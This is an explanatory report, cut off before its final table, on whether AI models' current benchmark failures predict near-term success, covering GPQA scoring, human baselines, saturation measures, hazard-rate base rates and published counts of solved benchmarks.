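# Does a capability AI models lack today predict that they will soon have it? Base rates from benchmark progress

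## Benchmarks, human baselines and what it means for a model to fail at a task

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large bodies of text to answer questions, write code and operate other software. Researchers track their progress with tests. Repeatedly, models have failed a test, somebody has published the failing score, and a later model has passed. Many people therefore expect that if the best model available fails at a task today, a model will manage it within a year or two. How strongly a failure today supports that expectation depends first on what the failure consists of.

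Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The frontier score on a benchmark is the best score that any model has reached by a given date. GPQA, a well-known science test, illustrates most of the complications with both terms.

### How GPQA produces a score

David Rein and colleagues built GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in late 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. "Google-proof" means that a clever outsider with a search engine should still fail, and the designers tested this on people. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access got 34% right, spending over half an hour per question on average. Random guessing would get 25%. People who had a PhD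 in the relevant field, or were working towards one, got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4, then the strongest model, got 39%.

Most scores that developers now publish are for GPQA Diamond, a subset containing the 198 questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one in three non-experts did. *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, includes an example question. The test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist clearly distinguish two quantum states that last a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second. A state's energy is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by its lifetime, which comes to a little under a millionth of an electronvolt for the shorter-lived state. Only one option, a ten-thousandth of an electronvolt, is larger than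 that.

Scoring a model on such questions takes several decisions. Vals AI sends the model the question and its options, and asks it to reason step by step and finish with a set phrase that names one letter. A short program finds that phrase in the reply and checks the letter against the answer key. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs most models sixteen times on the Diamond questions and reports the average, with an estimated standard error of around 2 to 3 points.

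The way a test is run can change a model's score considerably. Epoch AI gives no credit for a reply in the wrong format, and as a result three older models averaged between 13% and 15%, well below what random guessing would get. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, had an announced score of 65%, but Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, and attributes the gap to differences in the settings. *The Metanym Game* (2026) records that a cap on answer length once held Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Google model at the top of Vals AI's table, to 82 correct answers out of 198. A score therefore reflects both the model and the test set-up. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) accordingly includes the evaluation protocol, as well as the tasks, in its description of a benchmark.

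With that caveat, GPQA scores have clearly risen. In Vals AI's runs on the Diamond questions, GPT-3.5 scores 30.6% and GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 50.3%. By October 2026, the top score on the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, was GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%.

### Human baselines

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The capability gap is the difference between the frontier score and a stated threshold, which is very often a human baseline. When GPQA came out in late 2023, GPT-4 scored 26 points below the experts, or 35 points below their corrected score, but 5 points above the skilled non-experts. Whether models were "below human level" on GPQA in 2023 therefore depended on which group of humans was the baseline.

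The expert baseline for the Diamond questions also depends on which experts took the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, uses the expert validators' score of 81.2%. That score overstates expert performance, since the designers picked the Diamond questions partly because the validators had answered them correctly. OpenAI recruited its own PhD-holders to answer the questions, and its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that o1 was the first model to beat them. The recruits scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to a news report that the website Human Progress reposted. Models therefore passed the experts in September 2024 by OpenAI's baseline, and a few months later by Stanford HAI's, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%.

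The two baselines are more than 11 points apart, but this shifts the date by only a few months because scores were rising so fast. On a benchmark that gains 3 points a year, the same gap would shift it by nearly four years.

A human baseline is hard to interpret without a description of how it was measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge in AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, what their expertise was, how they were recruited, how much time and what resources they had, and what incentive they had to try hard. It also asks for any important differences between the human and AI tests. OpenAI's announcement says that the participants had PhDs but omits the other details. It sensibly warns that beating these people on these questions does not make o1 more capable than a PhD-holder in all respects.

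### What "the model cannot do it" can mean

People use this phrase for three situations that call for different predictions.

One way for a model to fail at a task is to score zero, or no better than chance, on a test of it. PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles, provides a clear example. When researchers scrambled the wording of the puzzles to disguise their structure, DeepSeek R1 solved 0 of 45 problems in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, according to figures that Stanford HAI reproduces. GPT-5 solved 7 of the same 45.

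A score of zero is hard to interpret because many scoring rules hide progress near the bottom of the scale. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the company Surge AI, asks models questions about long professional documents. It has 100 documents and 1,275 marking criteria, or about thirteen per document, and a model earns credit for a task only if it meets every one. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model meets each criterion independently with the same probability. At 50% per criterion it would pass about one task in 8,000, at 80% it would pass 5 or 6 in a hundred, and at 90% about a quarter. A model could therefore go from very poor to fairly competent on the individual criteria while its overall score stayed close to zero, where it would be indistinguishable from the score of a model that had not improved at all.

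A second situation is a low score with a foothold, meaning a score clearly above zero or chance, from which a trend can be measured. GPT-4's 39% on GPQA is an example. Guessing on 448 questions gives a score within about 4 points of 25% in 95% of attempts, so 39% is very unlikely to be luck. GPT-3.5's 30.6% is less clear, because it comes from only 198 questions, where guessing could fairly easily produce a score that far from 25%. Current examples are easy to find. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the best model on GDP.pdf, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of tasks, against 28.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), published in November, reports that the best model scores 12% on a broad test of professional and technical work.

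Some tasks have been tested only in passing or not at all. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of whether a model can get better at a strategy game over a long run of matches, as a person does, and describes the evidence so far as negative and surprisingly patchy. Other abilities are harder to test. Stanford HAI puts physical robotics among them, because unpredictable environments, hardware that differs between laboratories and the many valid ways to do a job make repeatable scoring difficult.

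Each of these situations gives a forecaster different information. A foothold shows the size of the gap and, once a second model has taken the test, how fast scores are changing. For example, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA and o1 scored 78% a little under a year after the test came out. That gives a rate of change, though the two scores come from different versions of the test and the rate may not continue. A score of zero shows a gap but no rate, because models could be improving steadily without it showing in the score, or not improving at all. A forecaster who has only the zero must estimate the rate from something else, usually progress on other tests. An untested task shows neither a rate nor a gap, since models may already be able to do it.

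In conversation, someone who has watched a chatbot fail a task twice will say that AI cannot do it, in the same tone they would use to report a score of 0 out of 45. The claim may well be true, but it rests on one model, one way of asking and no fixed scoring rule, and it would be hard to determine later when it stopped being true.

### When a benchmark is finished

"Solved", "superhuman" and "saturated" often appear as if they were the same word, and they mark different events.

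A benchmark is solved when the frontier score passes a fixed threshold, which the speaker has to name. With a threshold of 80%, o1 fell just short on GPQA Diamond in September 2024 and o3 solved it in late 2024. A model can pass the human baseline before or after that threshold. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, people get about 90% right, so a model at 82% would solve it at the 80% threshold but still read clocks worse than people.

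A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together near the top that it no longer distinguishes them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require that the leading models be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores be close to the benchmark's ceiling. They also build a numerical index from these two conditions. They define the ceiling as the best score yet observed, which may be below 100%. This is reasonable for GPQA Diamond, because an audit cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) found the large majority of its questions valid, which leaves room for a few that a model could miss because the question is faulty. When the leading models cluster at a low score, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated instead. The models may share a weakness, and a new kind of model can spread the scores out again.

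Vals AI's table from 1 September 2026 shows a saturated benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro is first with 95.45%, and Claude Fable 5 is tenth with 93.18%. The gap of 2.27 points is about four and a half questions out of 198. Treating each model's answers as an independent sample gives a standard error of about 2.3 points on the difference between two such scores, so the ranking within the top ten is almost uninformative. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February, and the stronger models released in the following months did not score higher. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new releases, and Artificial Analysis dropped it from its overall index on 4 September.

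By then models had been ahead of the experts for well over a year, and for much of that time the test could still separate stronger models from weaker ones. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5 scored 85.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 91.7%, both above the 81.2% baseline. Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of their definition because a benchmark can remain useful after models pass the human baseline, and because human performance is difficult to measure consistently.

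Saturated scores can also hide differences in capability between models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* used questions that the models all answered correctly. It had another model compare, in pairs, the full written records of how the models reached their answers, then used the comparisons to predict performance on harder questions. The predictions had about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. In mathematics, though, the method failed to beat the baseline in three of the periods examined. Judge models from late 2024 also underrated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

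How long a benchmark took to "fall" depends on the threshold used, so a forecast can be checked only if it specifies one. GPQA took under a year if the threshold is the score of OpenAI's group of experts, and about two and a half years if it is saturation, which the Epoch AI essay considered clear by May 2026.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an event happened within a given time. The past cases chosen as comparable are the reference class. For example, a family selling its house could estimate the chance of a sale within three months from the house itself, including its garden, kitchen and road noise, or from how quickly other houses sold. If 50 houses came onto the market in their town last spring and 35 sold within three months, the base rate is 70% and the reference class is the town's listings from that spring.

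Now suppose the house needs a new roof. Of those 50 houses, 8 also needed one, and 2 of the 8 sold in time, so the base rate in this narrower class is 25%. These 8 houses are more like the house in question than the full 50 are, but their base rate is less stable, because one more sale in time would have raised it to 37.5%. No formula settles how far to narrow the class.

Anyone who wants to turn past benchmarks into a probability faces the same choice. In late 2023, someone estimating whether models would outscore the experts on GPQA within two years could have counted all earlier language benchmarks, only multiple-choice tests of knowledge, or only tests on which the best model already had some success. That last group fit GPQA because GPT-4 started at 39%, but it doesn't apply to a task on which every model scores zero today.

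## The argument from closed gaps and its logical form

GPQA is one of many tests that looked out of reach for AI models until they did well on it a couple of years later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case that today's failures will be overcome in the same way in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that year after year sceptics had named something that deep learning, the method used to train today's language models, would never do, and "have been quickly proven wrong". He concluded that "you should never bet against deep learning". One of his examples is the economist Bryan Caplan, who bet in January 2023, after GPT-3.5 got a D on his midterm exam, that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029. GPT-4 got one two months later. Another example is MATH, a set of high-school competition problems released in 2021, when GPT-3 solved about 5% of them.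 Its designers doubted that larger models alone would be enough and thought the field would probably need new algorithms. The best score reached 50% by mid-2022 and was over 90% when Aschenbrenner wrote.

He expected models to beat GPQA next, within a generation or two. At the time, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% on the Diamond questions, and o1 passed OpenAI's expert baseline three months later.

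A list like this is a poor guide to the future unless there is reason to expect it to keep growing. Aschenbrenner's reason is that progress comes mainly from growth in "effective compute", the amount of computing used to train a model multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. He estimates that each factor grows about threefold a year, so effective compute grows about tenfold. He also counts gains from "unhobbling", which means releasing abilities a model already has, for example by letting it work through a problem step by step or use a web browser. He thought unhobbling could fix most of GPT-4's failures, and he expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027. If he is right about the cause, many of today's failures should disappear together.

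### Tasks with a foothold and tasks at zero

Aschenbrenner's examples are mostly tasks on which models already had some success, even if it was only 5% or a D. Ege Erdil's essay for Epoch AI, *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), deals with the harder case of tasks that AI cannot do at all. He thinks extrapolating from past scores fails badly for these tasks, though he accepts that it is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. When he wrote, AI systems did very poorly at robotics and remote office work, and a straight line through their scores might have put success decades or even centuries away. Erdil considers that unreasonable, because benchmark scores do not follow straight lines and sometimes jump from near zero.

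Erdil's case against extrapolation is largely historical. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers might take over, Frey and Osborne wrote that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning then produced programs that do many tasks even though no human understands their internal computations. Between 2012 and 2019 the most successful systems learned to predict labels from examples, and economists began to describe AI as a "prediction machine" whose main effect would be to make prediction cheap. Chatbots and image generators followed. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng showing what AI could do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics.

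Erdil sees the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of how much AI would raise economic output over ten years. Acemoglu used findings that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and that automation would be cost-effective for 23% of those. That leaves 4.6% of tasks, and cutting their cost by about 15% gives a total gain of about 0.7%. Erdil finds this reasonable for a technology that is like current language models but better, but objects that the list of affected tasks will not stay fixed. Most of the ten years are still to come, so it is too early to count Acemoglu's estimate as a failure.

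These cases show that forecasters tend to miss abilities nobody has thought to list. They are weaker evidence that any particular failure on today's list will go away. For example, someone in 2016 could have been entirely wrong about language and right about household robots.

For tasks that AI models cannot yet do at all, Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do them, and asks what resources it uses. He estimates that the brain does about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so learning to think like an adult takes at most about 10^24 operations, along with the data a person encounters in that time. He wrote that AI developers could already match this computation and data on most tasks, so they must lack the learning algorithm. The human genome limits that algorithm's size to well under 100 megabytes, and physical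 limits on how much useful computation evolution could have done imply that finding it takes much less than 10^45 operations.

Erdil turns this into a probability by treating each tenfold increase in total computing, from the amount used so far up to 10^45 operations, as equally likely to be the one that yields the algorithm. He estimates that 10^26 to 10^30 operations have been used so far and expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10^30, that growth would cover three of the fifteen remaining tenfold increases, which gives a 20% chance. Starting from 10^26, it would cover three of nineteen, or 16%. He halves the 20% because the model may be wrong, and arrives at a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

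The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that every tenfold step is equally likely, which Erdil defends only by saying that nothing better is available. It also gives a single probability for human-level AI as a whole, so it is little help in predicting whether models will soon read clocks reliably. For individual tasks, he offers only a rough order. He expects AI to do best where it has far more data than a person and where evolution has had little time to refine the human method, and therefore to master scientific reasoning before perception and movement.

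### The inference as a probability

To predict a new case from past ones, a forecaster needs a model of how gaps close. The simplest model assumes that every gap has the same constant hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a gap still open will close. If the hazard is h per year, the share of gaps still open after t years is e^(−ht).

Suppose that 60% of past gaps closed within two years, and that open gaps close at a constant rate h. Then 40% were still open after two years, so e^(−2h) = 0.4, and h = −ln(0.4)/2, or about 0.46 a year. The chance that an open gap closes in the next twelve months is 1 − e^(−0.46), or about 37%. Out of every hundred gaps, 37 close in the first year and 23 in the second, because fewer are left to close.

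Under this model, a gap that has been open for five years is as likely to close next year as one that opened yesterday. That is hard to believe, because harder tasks tend to stay open longer. Suppose there are 1,000 gaps, half with a hazard of 1.0 a year and half with a hazard of 0.1. In the first year, 63% of the fast gaps and 10% of the slow ones close, so the chance for a new gap is 36%, almost the same as before. After three years, only about 25 fast gaps and 370 slow ones are still open. About 16 of those fast gaps and 35 of the slow ones will close during the fourth year, which is 51 out of 395, or 13%.

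The same 1,000 gaps show the problem with reasoning from a list of successes. After three years about 605 gaps have closed, and 79% of those were fast, but only 6% of the gaps still open are fast. Someone who predicts from the closed gaps will therefore be far too optimistic about the rest.

In practice nobody knows the mix of hazards. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) covers the case where the hazard is constant but unknown. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success from a run of past trials, and makes the trials infinitely short. If something has not happened in T years, the chance that it will not happen in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T). A gap that has been open for three years therefore has a 25% chance of closing within the next year. Tom Davidson's model of when human-level AI will arrive uses similar reasoning.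 According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors*, it treats each calendar year as one trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success.

The three models give these chances that a gap will close within the next year:

| Time the gap has been open | Every hazard 0.46 | Half 1.0, half 0.1 | Hazard unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 37% | 35% | 92% |
| 1 year | 37% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 years | 37% | 13% | 25% |
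| 10 years | 37% | 10% | 9% |

The 92% estimate for a month-old gap is absurdly high for any task that looks hard. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula performs badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. The estimate also depends on when we start counting, since a benchmark that came out last month may test something that models have been failing at for years.

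A gap's own hazard can also rise. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that technology improves, so success may become more likely each year. In the mixed example, a new training method that raised the slow gaps' hazard from 0.1 to about 0.42 at the three-year mark would bring the chance for a three-year-old gap back to 36%. This is why a foothold is useful. If the score on a three-year-old benchmark has climbed from 40% to 75% against a threshold of 80%, the benchmark's age is no reason for pessimism. But age may be the only evidence available when the score has been zero throughout.

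### Shared causes

Counting closed gaps as separate pieces of evidence exaggerates how much they prove. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, and the leading models' performance rose on every major benchmark between 2020 and 2025. This suggests that a few shared causes, such as more computing power and better training methods, produced most of the progress. If those causes weaken, progress may slow on every benchmark at once.

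Shared causes affect the spread of outcomes more than the average. If ten open gaps are independent and each has a 37% chance of closing next year, the chance that none closes is about 1%. If there is instead a one-in-five chance that the shared causes stall and the hazard falls to 0.05, each gap's chance drops only to 30%, but the chance that none closes rises to 13%.

Aschenbrenner himself expects the causes to weaken. He describes current growth as a set of one-time gains. Spending on a single model has been rising from a million dollars towards a hundred billion, and the size of the economy will keep it from rising much further. Chips will soon be fully specialised for AI, and most of the available scientific talent will already be working on it. He thinks effective compute will grow several times more slowly after the early 2030s. If a hazard of 0.46 a year depends on tenfold yearly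 growth in effective compute, and falls in proportion when growth slows, a tenfold increase every four years would cut the yearly chance from 37% to 11%.

Aviation is the usual cautionary example. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, retells a parable in which aircraft grew faster and larger for decades before the Boeing 747, leading some people to expect commercial space travel soon.

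Some sceptics reject the inference altogether. One commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that extending a trend without a causal explanation is "not empiricism! It is mysticism!" The commenter quoted the physicist David Deutsch, who said that anyone who hears such a forecast is "being told a wizard did it". This is a fair complaint against a bare list of successes, but it has less force against Aschenbrenner, who names a cause. However, that cause explains why scores rise in general and gives little indication of which failures will end.

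The blogger Scott Alexander argues that people can extrapolate a trend even if they do not understand its cause. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* he agrees that every exponential trend flattens eventually, but says "this doesn't necessarily happen at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". Forecasters at the United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. Alexander suggests using Lindy's law as a default, under which a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

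The commenter objects that this is a rule of thumb named after a New York delicatessen, and that a driver who has just covered 100 metres and sees a wall 10 metres ahead should not expect to cover another 100. This is right when the wall is visible. When it isn't, Alexander's figure is reasonable, and it comes from the same formula as Sevilla and Erdil's, since 1 − 1/(1 + 2/7) is 22%. But the formula also applies to gaps, so a task that models have failed at since 2019 has a 22% chance of being solved within two years. Both estimates can be right, because AI can keep improving for years while a particular gap stays open. Someone who relies on the rule for the trend should accept it for the gap too, unless they know something more about the task.

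### Choosing the cases afterwards

Aschenbrenner lists things that sceptics said AI could not do and that it then did. He leaves out sceptical claims that have held up so far, so the list gives no base rate. Robotics may be one such omission, since he says in the same essay that it might take longer to work out. Published benchmarks are biased in a different way, because researchers choose which tests to build and report.

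Aschenbrenner's entries are also open to dispute. He counts the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those proved wrong, for predicting in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would be unable to reason about physical interactions with the real world, and he believes GPT-4 could do this a year later. GPT-4 could certainly answer written questions about objects, but LeCun may have meant something else, and someone compiling the list after seeing GPT-4 will tend to choose the interpretation that makes the prediction false.

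Sceptics pick their cases too. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* predicts that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can think and learn as broadly as people do, will not exist on that date "and AGI will still not be imminent". Its main evidence was that models did badly on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of visual puzzles that people find easy. The prediction may still come true, but its author chose the failures that looked most telling at the time, and both turned out to be ordinary gaps that later models closed.

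A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing the list of benchmarks before anyone knows the outcomes. They could take every benchmark published in a given year on which the best model scored below some threshold, and follow all of them, including those that nobody discusses any more. Even then, the older benchmarks that remain unsolved may be unusual. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found only two pre-2023 benchmarks in its collection on which no model had reached 80%, and both use video.

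### What counts as "soon"

The argument cannot be proved wrong unless it includes a deadline. At a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, a gap has a 10% chance of closing within one year, 39% within five and 63% within ten. A person who says that models will close this gap "soon" and a person who says that they are nowhere near closing it could both have these odds in mind.

Caplan's bet avoided the problem because it named the exam, the grade and the year. In general, such a forecast estimates the probability that some model will reach a set score on a named test by a set date, given how long the gap has been open and how the score has changed.

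### Failures that may need a new method

Some failures may reflect a limit of the whole approach that more computing will not remove. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, said in a 2024 podcast interview that large language models are a dead end on the road to AGI. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats his charge that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money and attention away from other approaches.

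People who expect AGI soon also name unsolved problems of this kind. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years. In April he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as problems researchers still had to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. For example, models do not update their underlying knowledge when they process something new, and it is not obvious that a larger model of the same design would.

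Alexander answers in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that needing a new method does not put a capability far in the future, because new methods keep arriving. His list of landmarks includes modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. Progress on MATH supports his view. Its designers said that the field would probably need new algorithms, and they were at least partly right. The model that reached 50% in 2022 answered each problem 64 times and took a majority vote, and step-by-step reasoning was coming into use at about the same time. These changes of method took about a year to arrive.

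Three landmarks in the sixteen years after 2010 give a hazard of about 0.19 a year, or a 31% chance of another within two years. That is a generous estimate of the chance that any one failure will be fixed, since Alexander picked the landmarks with hindsight and the next one may not help with the task in question. A practical test is whether the failure has already persisted through the arrival of a new method. No new method has arrived since the failures that first appeared in 2025, so nobody knows whether one would fix them. If models scored zero on a task in 2021 and still do after the arrival of both chatbots and reasoning models, the hazard for that task should be much lower.

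## Counts of how many benchmarks have been solved, and how quickly

A fair base rate needs a list of benchmarks chosen without regard to how they turned out. Three research groups have published sizeable counts of benchmark progress, but none of the counts quite meets that standard. They also measure different things, so averaging their headline figures would make no sense.

### The shapes of progress curves

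The largest count, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), predates ChatGPT. It covers 3,765 benchmarks for computer vision and language processing, using results from 2008 to mid-2021 in Papers With Code, a public repository. Ott and colleagues traced how the record score on each benchmark changed over time, then used a clustering program to group the curves by shape.

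They could do this for only 654 benchmarks, because they required at least five successive records spread over at least a year. Some benchmarks use more than one measure of performance, so the 654 produced 1,079 curves. Of these, 460 (43%) climbed fairly steadily, 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off, and 241 (22%) stayed flat or nearly flat for a long time and then jumped.

The jumps show that a score that has not moved for years can rise abruptly. Ott and colleagues suggest that some of them came from methods crossing between fields. Convolutional networks, for example, moved from image recognition to text, and transformers later moved from text to images. They conclude that progress on benchmarks "remains rather unpredictable and prone to unexpected bursts".

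Of the 619 curves with a long flat stretch, 241 (39%) jumped, but this figure is not a usable base rate for how often flat curves jump. The 378 curves that levelled off include benchmarks on which models had already reached the highest possible score and benchmarks that researchers had lost interest in. The sample also leaves out tasks that stayed out of reach throughout, because a benchmark on which nobody ever beat the first result has one record instead of the required five.

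### How many benchmarks have passed 80%

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, by Deveci and Ataman, lists 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used to evaluate their models, with scores from the companies' own publications up to August 2025. A benchmark counts as solved if a model from any of the three companies scored at least 80%. By that rule, models had solved 27. Fifteen of the other 25 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from earlier years.

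The paper concludes that "nearly all benchmarks released prior to 2025" had fallen, and a March 2026 summary of *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* repeats the claim. The paper's own figures contradict it. Ten of the unsolved benchmarks came out before 2025. Even if all 27 solved benchmarks were also that old, 10 out of 37, or 27%, would still have been open. The paper's appendix gives a release year for every benchmark, so an exact count is possible:

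| Release year | Benchmarks | Solved by August 2025 | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| 2025 | 18 | 3 | 17% |

Models had solved 24 of the 34 benchmarks from before 2025, or 71%. They had solved all but two of those from 2023 or earlier, but half of those from 2024. The two exceptions, ActivityNet (2015) and EgoSchema (2023), are both video tests.

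The table gives a rough estimate of how quickly models solve benchmarks. If releases were spread evenly through the year, the 2024 benchmarks were about 14 months old on average at the time of the count, and half had been solved. A constant hazard rate of 0.59 a year would produce that share. At the same rate, 18% of the 2025 benchmarks, which were about four months old on average, and 87% of those from before 2024 would have been solved. The actual shares were 17% and 89%. This rate implies that models solve about 45% of such benchmarks within a year of release, 70% within two years and 83% within three.

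These figures look better than they are for two reasons. First, some of the solved benchmarks never represented a missing capability. For example, the appendix lists MMMLU and MATH 500 under 2024, but MMMLU is a translation of a general-knowledge test from 2021, and MATH 500 is a selection of problems from MATH, also from 2021. Models could already do much of this work when the newer benchmarks appeared. Second, the constant rate fits the slowest benchmarks badly. At 0.59 a year, only about one benchmark in 400 would stay open for ten years, yet ActivityNet did. Some tasks evidently have a much lower rate, and 52 benchmarks are too few to show how common such tasks are.

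The paper also called it "highly plausible that within one or two years many" of the unsolved benchmarks would be solved. If the hazard of 0.59 had continued, models would have solved about 13 of the 25 by December 2026. The paper names only ActivityNet and EgoSchema among the 25, so a complete check of the forecast would first require rebuilding the list from the companies' announcements.

GraphWalks, which almost certainly belonged to the 25, is a clear success for the forecast. In this benchmark, a model receives a very long description of a network and has to follow the links. Epoch AI notes that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, reached 80%, when earlier scores had been below 40%. SWE-bench Verified, in which models have to fix real bugs in software projects, may be another success. The website Live in the Future dates its saturation to 2025 or 2026, although a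 benchmark can saturate below 80%. Two out of 25 would not count as "many", and these two cases don't show what happened on the other 23.

### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

Saturation is easier to observe than mastery because it requires only the scores of the leading models. Akhtar and colleagues searched 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. They kept only text benchmarks that had appeared in at least five of the reports and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current table of results. They then added others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests, for a total of 60.

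Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. The standard error estimates how much the gap might vary by chance on a test of that size. The index equals 1 when the top five models score the same, and falls towards 0 as the gap widens. They call an index of 0.7 or more high, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors, and 0.9 or more very high.

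On MATH-500, for example, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The estimated standard error of the gap is 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and the index is 0.92. By this measure the benchmark is very highly saturated.

The standard error of 3.4 points is large for 500 questions and scores this close to 100% because Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of 500 questions as if it had only about 22, the square root of 500. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost automatically look unsaturated. If all 500 questions counted in full, the standard error would be about 0.7 points and the index would drop to 0.14, which they call low.

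They tested this choice across the whole collection. The ranking of benchmarks barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the headline count of 29 out of 60 benchmarks that are highly or very highly saturated.

The headline count also doesn't show how many benchmarks models have mastered. LiveBench, a regularly updated test of general abilities, has an index of 0.99 even though the leading models score only about 79% on it, which Akhtar and colleagues attribute to stagnation. Conversely, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, is unsaturated in their data, although models had already passed 80% on it according to the list in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*.

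Age also matters much less for saturation than for reaching 80%. Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Reaching a threshold takes time, but the leading models can have similar scores on a new benchmark at almost any level. In a regression on all the properties they recorded, age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows.

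They also checked whether the way a benchmark is made affects how long it lasts:

- **Expert authors.** Benchmarks that experts wrote were less saturated than others of a similar age, and several stayed unsaturated for years, including the ARC-AGI puzzles and BIG-Bench Hard. Crowdsourced tests were more saturated, but they were also older, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the authors.
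- **Private test questions.** Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference. Akhtar and colleagues list it among the "myths" about preventing saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and so small a group could easily hide a real effect.
- **Answer format.** Tests that ask for free-form answers saturated about as often as multiple-choice tests.

Expert authorship is a modest reason to expect a benchmark to stay unsolved longer than average. The finding about private questions is too weak to shift a forecast either way.

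### Estimating the time to solution when some benchmarks are still open

People often describe the speed of progress by the median lifespan of benchmarks, meaning the time from launch to saturation. Live in the Future lists six well-known benchmarks with rough launch and saturation years, and estimates that those launched since 2020 typically lasted about two years. It infers that a benchmark introduced in January 2026 will stop distinguishing the top models by early 2028.

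All six benchmarks on that list had already saturated, so it leaves out every benchmark that models still fail. It also sets aside ImageNet, an image-recognition test that lasted about eight years, as an outlier from a different era. There are reasons for doing so, but it removes the slowest case.

In statistical terms, a benchmark that is still unsolved is censored, meaning we know only that its time to solution is longer than its age when last checked. Leaving out censored benchmarks makes progress look too fast, but counting them as permanent failures makes it look too slow, because some will be solved later.

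The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, avoids both errors. It counts each benchmark for as long as anyone tracked it. Each time a benchmark is solved, the estimated share still unsolved is multiplied by the fraction of the remaining benchmarks that stayed unsolved.

The ten benchmarks below illustrate the method. The first six solution dates given only as years come from Live in the Future. GPQA Diamond and GraphWalks count as solved on the date a model first reached 80%. ActivityNet and EgoSchema are censored at August 2025, the date of the count in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*.

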